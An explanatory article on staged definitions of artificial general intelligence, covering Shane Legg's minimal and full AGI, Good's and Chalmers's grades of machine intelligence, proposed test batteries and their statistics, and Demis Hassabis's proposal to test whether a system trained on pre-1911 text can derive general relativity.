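# Staged definitions of artificial general intelligence: minimal AGI, full AGI and artificial superintelligence

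## How one term came to need several stages

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose mental abilities are roughly as broad as a person's. A narrow AI, by contrast, might play the board game Go better than any human but be unable to do anything else. OpenAI and other large companies have declared AGI a goal, and executives and researchers publish predictions of when it will arrive. But they disagree about what would count as AGI, and several researchers have stopped treating it as one threshold. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, distinguishes three stages. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, full AGI can achieve everything that human cognition can, and artificial superintelligence lies somewhere far beyond that.

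### From a book title to a kind of machine

Legg also suggested the term, although he was not the first to use it. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper on the arms races that new technologies might set off. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could gain general knowledge, work with it and reason from it, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The last condition mattered most to him. A system did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, so long as it could replace a person in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Gubrud thought weapons development during the Cold War had been slowed because people get tired,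 make mistakes and resist orders.

He did not expect machines to stay at the human level for long, because a machine that reasoned as well as a person would probably be more capable overall. It would work without breaks and have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling.

Legg and his colleagues did not know of the paper. In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel says in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this was too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the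 same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin decided against that phrase because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to some good programs, and because the philosopher John Searle had used "strong AI" to mean the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Goertzel was not very enthusiastic about the new term, and said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that it lacked "a certain pizazz". He also thought "general" was slightly misleading, since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

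The term AGI first referred to a body of research. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) applied it to work that aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term, which set that work apart from ordinary AI research. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the book's description of the intended systems, which have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and can solve many kinds of complex problems. They can also learn to solve problems they knew nothing about when they were created. The description doesn't compare these systems with humans. A system could fit it while reasoning worse than a ten-year-old or better than anyone alive, so a reader could not use it to tell when researchers had succeeded.

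AGI was first the name of a field of study, for which the lack of a definition hardly matters. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Legg explained that people took the term up online and very soon began to ask when AGI would arrive. By then, he said, AGI had become "a category of artifacts", which needs a definition. He had not supplied one at the start, and he conceded that this was perhaps a mistake.

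### The terms of comparison

Legg and Goertzel popularized a description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, points out that this description leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?"

A cognitive task, such as planning a holiday, requires thought but no physical skill. Morris and colleagues include learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help among the abilities a general system must have. They hold that physical skill makes a system more general but is not required. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, however, has proposed five tests of AGI that include cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen, which a program without a body cannot do.

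Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. A program that translates a business letter better than nine in ten translators has high performance at that task. Generality is the range of tasks over which a system reaches a given performance. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any accountant, but it has almost no generality because it cannot do other kinds of tasks, such as writing an email.

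The meaning of "human level" depends on the reference group, the people with whom a system is compared. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would include only people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A program that drafts contracts could do better than most people in that sample but worse than nearly every lawyer.

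An AI system has an uneven, or jagged, profile when it is far above people at some tasks and below them at others. In December 2025, Legg gave the example of systems that could speak about 150 languages, which no person can, but could not reliably judge which of two cars in a picture was bigger when the bigger one was further away. Such a system has no single level of performance, so there is no simple answer to whether it has reached human level, even when everyone agrees on which tasks to test and which people to compare it with.

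### One word, several dates

Two forecasters with identical beliefs can give different dates for AGI. Suppose both expect machines to match typical adults at cognitive tasks in three years, and the greatest scientists and composers in fifteen. If one uses "AGI" for typical ability and the other reserves it for exceptional ability, the first will say AGI is three years away and the second will say fifteen. Listeners would mistake this difference in definition for a twelve-year disagreement about progress.

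Legg said in the Google DeepMind interview that when he talks to people whose dates for AGI differ from his, he often finds that they are using another definition, and in some cases he agrees with what they think will happen. This is anecdotal, and in other cases people may disagree about what the machines will do as well as about what the term means. A date alone doesn't show which kind of disagreement it is. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) compare seven predictions, from 2026–2027 for Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic to 2040–2050 or later for Yann LeCun of Meta. They suspect that the spread reflects the lack of an agreed definition. That may well be right, but their table doesn't record what each person meant by AGI, so readers can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from different definitions.

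People can also disagree in this way about a system that already exists. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models of that year, including GPT-4, were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt such a wide range of things. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues sort definitions by how demanding they are, and place these two definitions three levels apart. They object to the less demanding definition because they think a general system must also perform well, and a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet good enough across its range.

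Legg says that some people pictured AGI from early on as distant and transformative, and so came to define it by its effects, such as economic growth. His own minimal AGI does not guarantee such effects, because it only has to match a typical person, not a Mozart or an Einstein. A laboratory could therefore build minimal AGI without any unusual economic growth that year, and someone who defines AGI by growth could accept every test result and still deny that the system was AGI.

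### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Chalmers's three grades

Grading machine intelligence is an older idea than the term AGI. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) sketched a sequence of machines in the collection *The Scientist Speculates*. He suggested that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, unable to play draughts. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a small percentage on top of that would pay for "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

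The prices were guesses, but they imply that the gap between an ordinary human mind and an exceptional one is small. Legg is more cautious. He thinks a machine with typical human abilities would not show that its builders know everything they need for the most extraordinary human feats, which is why he separates minimal AGI from full AGI.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them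 how to control it. His definition is much stricter than his argument requires, because it covers all intellectual activities and compares the machine with the cleverest person at each. A machine that was excellent at designing machines but bad at poetry could start the same process.

The philosopher David Chalmers added the steps below Good's machine. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" only for artificial intelligence that is "at least as intelligent as an average human". AI+ is "more intelligent than the most intelligent human". AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Every AI++ is therefore also an AI+ and an AI. These grades resemble Legg's stages but do not match them exactly, because full AGI is at the top of the human range and AI+ begins just past it.

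Chalmers used the grades to split Good's argument into three claims that a critic could attack separately: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. The move from AI to AI+ depends on whether people build AI by a method they can go on improving. Machine learning is probably such a method, but simulating a human brain may not be, because a more faithful simulation of the same brain is not more intelligent. The move from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This thesis could fail. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation yielded only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the endless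 series would compound to a gain of about 21 per cent, far less than the difference between a mouse and a person.

All of this assumes a measure that gives any system, human or artificial, a single score for intelligence. Chalmers acknowledges that this is a simplification, and that if his argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. The problem is worse for AI++, the top grade, because it depends on the distances between scores, whereas AI and AI+ need only a ranking. Suppose a mouse scores 1, the cleverest human 100 and a machine 250. The machine counts as AI++ because it is 150 points above the human, who is 99 above the mouse. Replacing each score with its base-10 logarithm preserves the ranking but changes the scores to 0, 2 and about 2.4. The machine is now only 0.4 above the human, who is 2 above the mouse, so it no longer counts. It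 would have needed an original score of 10,000 to qualify on the new scale. Chalmers replies that only measures that match our intuitive sense of intelligence should be admissible. That is reasonable, but it makes the boundary of superintelligence depend on intuition.

When a system's abilities are uneven, even its ranking is in doubt. For readers who reject a single score, Chalmers restates the argument in terms of separate capacities. Let G be a capacity, perhaps programming, such that more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. Let H be a capacity people care about, perhaps a kind of reasoning, that rises whenever G rises enough. If people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, then G and H will both explode unless something prevents it. This version doesn't require a definition of intelligence, but it no longer places systems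 on a single scale. A system can be strong in programming and weak in something else, and whether a given capacity rises with G is an empirical question. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

### Four kinds of criterion

Current schemes separate their stages by four kinds of criteria. The oldest is comparison with people, as in Chalmers's average human, Legg's typical person, and the percentiles of skilled adults that Morris and colleagues use. The second is a cognitive profile, which scores each mental faculty separately. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including memory, attention, learning and social cognition, and place a system within the range of human scores on each. The third is the work a system can do without direction or correction. Gubrud's machines that take over a human job suggest this criterion, as do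 the words "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter. The fourth is task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need for work that the system can finish at a stated success rate. By that measure, a system that can be trusted with a ten-minute job ranks below one that can be trusted with a week's work, regardless of their exam scores.

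## Minimal AGI, the abilities of a typical person

In the December 2025 interview for Google DeepMind, Legg defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He gave nearly the same definition in Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, but called such a machine simply AGI. By 2025 he sometimes added "minimal" to distinguish it from full AGI.

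Without the word "typically", the definition sets a much harder standard. AI Business, in *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), reported that Legg, speaking at the SXSW festival, described a system that can do the "cognitive things people can do and possibly more". Taken literally, this would require the system to prove new theorems and compose symphonies, because some people can. Legg probably didn't intend a change, since he used "typically" both before and after the talk. But anyone who heard only the 2024 version could reasonably think he meant what he now calls full AGI.

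### Why people are the measure

In his 2008 doctoral thesis, Legg looked for a mathematical definition of intelligence that would apply to any agent, not just people. The Legg-Hutter score, which he developed with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, adds up how well an agent performs in every environment that a computer program could produce. It gives more weight to simpler environments, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit of length halves the weight.

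The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg told Patel that the theory leaves the choice of language (the "reference machine") open, and that no choice is universally correct. If a board game takes 20 bits to describe in one language and 30 in another, it has about a thousand times less weight in the second. Two researchers using different languages could therefore apply the formula correctly and still disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent. Nobody can compute the exact score anyway, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

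Legg responded by giving up the neutral standpoint and taking human intelligence, in the environments people live in, as the reference. He argued that we know human intelligence exists and that it has changed the world. It is also what people usually have in mind when they think about intelligence. These are good reasons, but the choice limits what the definition can measure. An agent that did well in a huge number of abstract environments could have a very high Legg-Hutter score and still not be a minimal AGI, because it couldn't follow a conversation.

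### Where the bar stands

Legg sets the bar at typical human ability for two reasons. If it were lower, a system could pass while failing at things we expect of people. If it were much higher, many people would fail, although we believe that people have general intelligence. To be consistent, we can't require a machine to do what ordinary adults can't, such as finding a successor to quantum theory, before we agree that it has general intelligence.

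This argument also causes a problem for Legg's own standard, because a typical person does not have every typical ability. Most adults can recognise a friend's face, find their way back to a parked car, read a newspaper article aloud and clap in time to a song, but many lack at least one of these abilities. If 95 per cent of adults could do each of 100 tasks, and being unable to do one had no connection with being unable to do another, fewer than one adult in a hundred could do them all. Real weaknesses tend to occur together, so the true figure would be higher, but a long enough list would still exclude many people.

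A machine that can do everything people typically can would have a fuller set of abilities than most individuals. One defence of this standard is that it describes the normal abilities of the species, much as an anatomy textbook describes a normal body that few readers have in every detail. This is probably the best reading of Legg's definition, but it weakens his claim that a higher standard would be unfair to people, since many people would fail this one too.

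*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets out a large collection of tests of specific cognitive abilities. Its standard is what well-educated individuals can frequently do. It expressly excludes the combined knowledge and skill of all such individuals, which would be superhuman.

### A battery of tests, then a search

Legg proposes testing for minimal AGI in two phases. In the first, testers give the system a battery of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they already know how well people typically do. If the system falls short on any of them, it does not qualify.

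If the system passes, a team of people spends "a month or two or whatever" trying to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. They may use any method they like, including looking inside the system. For example, if they learned that it could not store what users told it from one day to the next, they would know to try tasks that depend on the previous day's conversation. One confirmed failure again disqualifies the system. If the team finds none after a few months, Legg would accept that the system is a minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

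The plan has become more specific since 2023, when Legg told Patel that he would want a comprehensive set of tests followed by a deliberate search for failures. He said the search was necessary because nobody could list everything people can do, but he did not say how long it should last or mention looking inside the system. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes the search in the 2025 plan as lasting months, which fits Legg's looser remarks but is longer than the shortest period he suggested.

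The search also guards against a system that does well only because it was trained on the test material. Burnell and colleagues warn that many of the best existing tests are public, so a system's training data may have included the questions or their solutions. They want private tasks and an independent third party to check both the tasks and the results. They also found large gaps in what existing tests cover, especially in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Legg's first phase would therefore require a good deal of new work before anyone could run it, including collecting human results for each task.

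### What was missing in 2025

Legg did not think the systems of December 2025 would pass. He gave two main examples of what they lacked, and added that they were still worse than people at many other cognitive tasks.

The first was continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills over an extended period, as a new employee does when learning a job. AI systems learned from an enormous collection of data during training and then changed little while people used them. Legg had described the underlying problem to Patel in 2023. A language model has a context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which he compared to a person's working memory. It also has weights, the numerical settings that training slowly adjusts, which he compared to the brain's cortex. People also have episodic memory, which falls between the two and lets them hear a name once and remember it the next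 day. In 2025 Legg suggested that a system might first keep new information in a separate store, and that further training could later build it into the underlying model.

His second example was visual reasoning. Systems were good at recognising objects but unreliable at reasoning about a scene, as in his example of the two cars. When shown a diagram of points connected by lines, they also often struggled to count the lines meeting at one point, which a person can do by looking there and counting. Legg thought that more training data of the right kind would help with visual reasoning, whereas continual learning would need changes to the systems' design. He saw no fundamental obstacle to either.

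The two gaps are not equally easy to detect in a test. A tester can check in seconds whether a system counts lines correctly, so the battery could include hundreds of diagrams. But a team that has two months cannot watch a system learn a job that takes people a year to learn, and testers could miss an inability in both phases if it shows only after six months. They could use shorter tasks instead, such as learning an invented card game and playing it better a week later, but they would then be assuming that a system that learns for a week can learn for a year.

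In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, still considered continuous learning unsolved, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In September of that year, Legg said it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

### Exams, kitchens and a million dollars

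In the Google DeepMind interview, Fry asked Legg about three other proposed tests. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 questions across the humanities and natural sciences. Another is much like Marcus's kitchen test, but the machine would first be trained as a chef. The third would test whether a machine given $100,000 could make $1 million.

Legg responded directly only to the money test. He said that a lot of people would struggle with it, and that a trading program might pass it but be unable to do anything else. He chose his own bar so that an ordinary person would meet it and a narrow machine would not.

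He also objected to any fixed set of tasks, because a system might do every task in the set and still fail at something basic that almost anybody can do. This applies to Humanity's Last Exam, although he didn't discuss it by name. A system could answer specialist questions in dozens of subjects and still miscount the lines in a diagram. His second reason for the bar also counts against the exam, because an ordinary adult would do very badly on it.

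Legg also said nothing specific about the kitchen. His definition covers only cognitive tasks, so a machine would need to be able to plan the meal and work out from a picture where a stranger probably keeps the saucepans, but it would not need hands or the skill to avoid dropping the eggs. Cooking tests these cognitive abilities together with physical skill, and a failure would not show which was missing.

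All three tests do have the advantage of being easier to score than Legg's. For example, anyone can check whether a bank balance has reached a million dollars. To apply Legg's test, people must first agree on thousands of tasks and on how well a typical person does each one.

### Which people?

Legg does not say whose abilities count as typical, and the choice of comparison group changes what a machine has to do. Most people in the sample that Burnell and colleagues propose, all of whom have finished secondary school, will have learned to solve an equation such as 3x + 5 = 20. Many adults elsewhere in the world never had the chance to learn. A machine that could not solve such an equation might fail when compared with that sample but pass when compared with adults worldwide.

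The definition also depends on how many people must be able to do something before it counts as typical. If more than half is enough, a task that 55 per cent of adults can do belongs in the test. Raising the requirement to 95 per cent would leave a much shorter list of very basic tasks. Legg says he has in mind failures that would surprise us in a person, which suggests a figure well above half, but he gives no number.

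Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, use the median of a human sample as one of their markers. They expect a system that scores above the median in all ten of their faculties to perform well in many real situations. The Competent level in the scheme by Morris and colleagues also starts at the median, but for skilled adults. A median score in a whole faculty is a weaker requirement than Legg's. The simplest way to calculate such a score is to combine the results of many tasks, so excellent results on some can make up for complete failure on others. A system that could never count the lines in a diagram would fail Legg's test, but it could still beat the median for perception if it recognised objects well enough.

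### Which tasks?

Whether a task counts as something people can typically do depends on how it is described. Nearly everyone can speak a language fluently, but there is no single language that most people speak. Most people can find their way around their own neighbourhood, but hardly anyone could do so in any particular neighbourhood a tester might choose. Almost no ability is typical when described this specifically. With general descriptions, a system could satisfy "speaks a language" with English alone, which seems right, since we ask only one language of a person. General descriptions suit Legg's purpose better, but the important abilities are then often abilities to learn, such as getting to know a new neighbourhood in a few weeks.

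The word "cognitive" also needs a boundary. Legg gave a rule of thumb in the Google DeepMind interview while discussing which jobs AI would affect. If a person can do a job entirely over the internet with an ordinary laptop, camera and microphone, it is probably cognitive work. The rule would count tutoring a child by video call but not plumbing. It works less well for jobs that mix cognitive and physical work. A nurse might be able to judge through a camera that a patient looks worse, but she may also rely on touch and smell.

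Testers must decide which tools to allow. Most adults can multiply two six-digit numbers with pen and paper, but very few can do it in their heads. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to do the tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and access to external tools. They also want to test AI systems with their built-in tools, but acknowledge that this makes comparison difficult because testers usually restrict the tools people may use. A system with a built-in calculator would have an unfair advantage over a person without one, but removing the calculator would change the product being tested.

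Legg's definition has no limit on cost or time. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a programming error in one minute is likely to be much more useful than one that needs six hours. Both could count as minimal AGI. Legg seems to accept this consequence. According to AI Business, he said at SXSW that AGI might come soon but that its practical deployment was decades away, partly because the cost of AI would have to fall.

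### One failure in five thousand

The rule that a single failure disqualifies a system is stricter than it sounds. Legg has not published figures for it, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If a system has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at each of 5,000 tasks, and the results are independent, its chance of passing them all is about 0.7 per cent. On average, it would fail five. To have a 50 per cent chance of passing them all, it could fail no more than about one task in 7,200.

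People do not meet that standard. An adult who answered 5,000 easy questions would misread some of them or lose concentration, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues also note that an AI system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task, particularly one with several steps. If one bad run were enough to disqualify a system, whether a very good one passed would depend mostly on luck.

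The test therefore needs either repeated attempts or some tolerance for errors. The table compares a system that fails one attempt in 1,000 with one that fails one in 20, again on the assumption that failures are independent.

| Rule for a battery of 5,000 tasks | Chance of passing if 1 attempt in 1,000 fails | Chance of passing if 1 attempt in 20 fails |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each task, no failures allowed | 0.7% | Almost zero |
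| One attempt at each task, up to ten failures allowed | 98.6% | Almost zero |
| Three attempts at each task, at least one success needed | Over 99.9% | 54% |
| Three attempts at each task, at least two successes needed | 98.5% | Almost zero |

Allowing ten failures has a serious weakness, although it looks reasonable in the table, because real failures are often not independent. A system might do everything else perfectly but always fail the same ten tasks that involve counting lines in diagrams. It would pass despite having the kind of gap that Legg wants to find. Repeated attempts would expose this gap, because random slips usually disappear on a second or third try, while failures caused by a missing ability persist. Requiring two successes out of three seems the best of these rules, since requiring only one is too generous to a system that is often wrong.

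At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis rejected the suggestion that human abilities are uneven in the way AI abilities are. He said that an expert does not make mistakes on trivial problems and will always find a way to work through them, according to Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026). The first claim is too strong, because good accountants do sometimes add up a column wrongly. But they can usually find and correct the error when someone points out that the total is wrong, which makes the second claim more plausible. It is therefore fair to give a machine another attempt and to count it as failing only if it keeps getting the answer wrong.

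### When nobody finds a gap

The second phase can show only that a particular team found no gaps in the time available, and a better team might have found some. Random testing would allow a numerical estimate. If a system succeeded at 3,000 tasks chosen at random from everything people can typically do, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail at fewer than about one in 1,000 of such tasks. In a collection of a million tasks, that could still mean up to about 1,000 failures. A team that looks for weak points is more likely to find them, but if it finds none, the result doesn't provide an estimate of this kind.

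Legg accepts that a hidden gap is possible. He told Patel in 2023, and repeated in substance to Fry, that a failure nobody can find with some effort makes no practical difference. This is persuasive if the purpose is to decide whether a machine belongs in the same broad category as human intelligence, because we call people intelligent without requiring proof that they have no hidden cognitive weaknesses.

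The reply is weaker when many people will depend on the system. Suppose 50 testers each try 100 tasks a day for 60 days, making 300,000 attempts. A system that handles 100 million requests a day would receive that many in under five minutes. Its users could soon find failures that the team missed, and some could be serious. Legg doesn't claim that passing the test would make a system safe. Elsewhere in the Google DeepMind interview he says that complete reliability is impossible, just as no surgeon can honestly promise that an operation is 100 per cent safe. He says developers should monitor their systems after release and withdraw them if failures become unacceptable.

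A team that finds a failure must also show that people can typically do the task. In the first phase testers have measured how well people do, but in the second the team needs only to find something "that we believe people can typically do", and that belief can be wrong. Many people make mistakes on puzzles that look easy, and a team under pressure to find failures will tend to collect those puzzles. Testing each candidate task on a sample of people before it counts would solve this at little cost.

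It is less clear how to classify a system if someone finds a genuine gap a year after it has passed. Legg's definition suggests that it was never a minimal AGI, while his appeal to practical purposes suggests that it was close enough. He expects such arguments to fade as systems become so capable that people simply call them AGI. People could start doing so well before any system passes his test. In 2025 some people outside the technology industry were asking him whether AI didn't already have human intelligence, because it spoke more languages than they did and was better at mathematics.

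## Full AGI, the whole range of human thought

Legg's second stage, full AGI, is for an AI that can achieve "the full spectrum of what's possible with human cognition", including inventing theories in physics and mathematics, composing great symphonies and writing great literature. He adds this stage because a machine could pass every test in his battery without having an original idea in physics, since most people never have one.

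In the Google DeepMind interview, he argued for the extra stage because some people do these extraordinary things, and an AI that does only what people typically do might not be able to. Building that AI would not necessarily show that we know "all the recipes and algorithms" such feats require. He concluded that we need a separate name for an AI that can do them, because only building one would show that we had fully reached the human level.

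The step from typical to extraordinary ability is the doubtful one. A minimal AGI has to do the same tasks as a typical mind, but possibly by other means. It might learn to plan holidays by training on millions of human examples, and that method could fail for a theory nobody has written down yet. The step might be smaller for a system that copied a typical mind. Einstein had the same kind of brain as other people, and if Good was right about the price of a baby Newton, anyone who could build a typical mind would already know nearly everything they needed to build an exceptional one. Legg claims only that typical ability doesn't guarantee exceptional ability, and that seems right.

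### Hassabis keeps the plain name

Hassabis, who runs the laboratory where Legg works, defines AGI itself in terms close to Legg's second stage. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz reports that Hassabis defines it as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all". At Davos in January 2026, Kantrowitz asked him about the wish of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that everyone could agree that we had already "whooshed by" AGI and were moving towards superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed and said that AGI should not become a marketing term.

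He meant this to include the greatest scientists and artists. In science, the system would have to come up with a new theory, as Einstein did with general relativity. Solving a problem, even one as hard as predicting the shapes of proteins, would not be enough. In art, it would have to create a completely new genre, as Picasso and Mozart did, rather than a pastiche of existing work. He also included physical intelligence, and mentioned the elite athletes who were in Davos that day.

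Legg's definition does not include this last requirement, so a program with no body could be a full AGI in his sense but would fail the definition Hassabis gave at Davos. Hassabis may not hold to the requirement very firmly, because a month later he defined AGI by cognitive capabilities alone. They differ more over when to use the term "AGI". If a system passed Legg's two-phase test but had no new ideas, Legg would call it AGI, or minimal AGI, while Hassabis would say that AGI had not arrived.

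Some critics of the industry accept this demanding definition. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) quotes the Davos definition and says he shares it, although he thinks Hassabis's more recent forecasts put AGI far too early.

### One genius or all of them

"The full range of human cognition" could mean that a system matches a single exceptional person. A minimal AGI that was also as good at mathematics as Srinivasa Ramanujan would then qualify, even if it wrote music no better than a typical adult. It could also mean that a system matches the best person in every field, such as Ramanujan in mathematics, Mozart in music and Einstein in physics.

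Nobody has met the stricter standard. Neither Einstein nor Mozart excelled in the other's field. Even someone with enough talent for every field would run out of time. If it took ten years to reach the front rank of one field, twenty fields would take two centuries. Hassabis advised students at the Indian Institute of Science to become expert in "two or more areas", a sensible goal for a person but far fewer than the standard requires.

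A machine that met this standard would have wider abilities than any person who has ever lived. It would qualify as Chalmers's AI+ under almost any reasonable way of adding up abilities. It could also do work that no individual can. Hassabis told the same students that many of the best modern inventions come from the intersection of two or more subjects. Twenty fields can be paired in 190 ways, and the machine would be among the best in both fields of each pair.

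Very little would then separate full AGI from superintelligence. Superintelligence still means going far beyond the best people, not just matching them. But AI systems are better in some fields than in others, and there is no reason for a system to stop improving in mathematics at exactly Ramanujan's level while it catches up in music. By the time it matched the best human in its weakest field, it would probably be well past the best humans in its strongest fields.

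Kantrowitz put this objection to Hassabis at Davos, suggesting that something able to do all these things would count as superintelligence. Hassabis said it would not, "because the individual humans could", and named Einstein and the physicist Richard Feynman. This answer works only under the lenient standard, in which AGI has to match one exceptional person. But his definition needs the strict standard, because he had just said that the system must be able to do such things "across all these domains", and no individual human could.

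The two views can be reconciled, because both men talk about what a method can produce as well as what one machine can do. Legg asks whether we know the recipes, and Hassabis says that new theories are rare but possible "with the human brain architecture". A design would then count as full AGI if one copy, with the right education, could become a physicist of Einstein's rank and another a composer of Mozart's. The human brain covers the whole range in the same way, having produced every genius so far but never all of them in one person. This seems the fairest standard, although neither Legg nor Hassabis states it. It would mean judging a design by its best copies rather than by the one a customer happens to be using.

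### Relativity from old books

On 17 February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a system with a knowledge cutoff of about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. He called this "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system", according to the Indian Institute of Science's own transcript, *Fireside Chat* (2026). The transcript dates Einstein's theory to 1950, which must be a slip for 1915, the year given in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

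Other researchers had already described such a test, but as a way to identify candidates for superintelligence. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) argued that a machine able to reproduce one of humanity's greatest insights would have at least matched our best thinkers, and so might surpass them. Hassabis would take the same kind of feat as showing that AGI had arrived. A later article with the same main title, by Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), presents the test more modestly as a test of whether AI can generate transformative science.

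The 2025 version sets out a procedure, with special relativity as its example:

1. The developers specify their system and how they will train it, and a committee checks the plan for bias.
2. The committee reveals which breakthrough the system must reproduce.
3. The system trains on a collection of material that contains nothing from after the breakthrough.
4. Historians of science supply the questions that puzzled people at the time, such as how light behaves. They must word them without hinting at the solution, or even that there is one.
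5. The system may ask for experiments. A separate team gives it the results if people could have done those experiments then, but can refuse any that would cost far more than the original discovery required.
6. The system continues until it offers a theory or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or includes it.

Benrimoh and colleagues exclude discoveries made by chance, such as penicillin, or by exhaustive search, which is how they classify the periodic table. They also consider only physics and mathematics, because it would be hard to judge when a machine's artistic breakthrough was equivalent to a human one. The Picasso and Mozart parts of Hassabis's definition therefore have no comparable test.

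Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. A scanned Victorian textbook, for instance, might have a modern introduction that mentions Einstein. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checked for such leaks by asking models trained on historical text about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff is a sign that newer material got in.

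Testers also can't just ask an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1911. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a language model with 20 billion weights on pairs of rival explanations from five episodes, three historical and two invented. The model had to pick the explanation that reinterpreted the facts, as Einstein's did when compared with the older theory of Hendrik Lorentz. It was right 87 per cent of the time when it saw the real names but only 48 per cent when the researchers had replaced them, and guessing would have scored 50. Relativity was the only historical case in which it still scored 100 per cent, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The model was small by the standards of 2026 and the experiment used only five episodes, so the result is limited evidence about the best systems. But it shows that a machine can easily appear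 to reason its way to relativity when it is remembering the answer.

Removing all modern text creates the opposite problem, because so little is left. *GPT-1905*, a language model with a cutoff just before special relativity, was trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English books and newspapers, while leading models are trained on trillions. If such a model fails, it may be because it had too little training data, and Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system could fail their test and still make great discoveries with today's data. One way around both problems is to give a system an artificial world with hidden laws and see whether it can find a simple theory of it. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) suggest this alongside Hassabis's test in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*. Nobody has written about an invented world's physics, so the answer can't leak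 into the training data.

A system that fairly passed Hassabis's test would have matched one exceptional person in one field. That would be strong evidence of exceptional ability in physics, but the system might still be unable to compose a decent song or learn a new job. Passing would therefore not establish that it has all the cognitive capabilities of humans, which is how Hassabis defines AGI.

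### Whether the stages come in order

Full AGI cannot arrive before minimal AGI, because the whole range of human cognition includes the typical part. But machines can acquire exceptional abilities before typical ones. Shalyt and colleagues describe AI systems that have disproved open mathematical conjectures, including one by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Hardly any adults could do that, whereas nearly all are capable of the continual learning that AI systems lacked.

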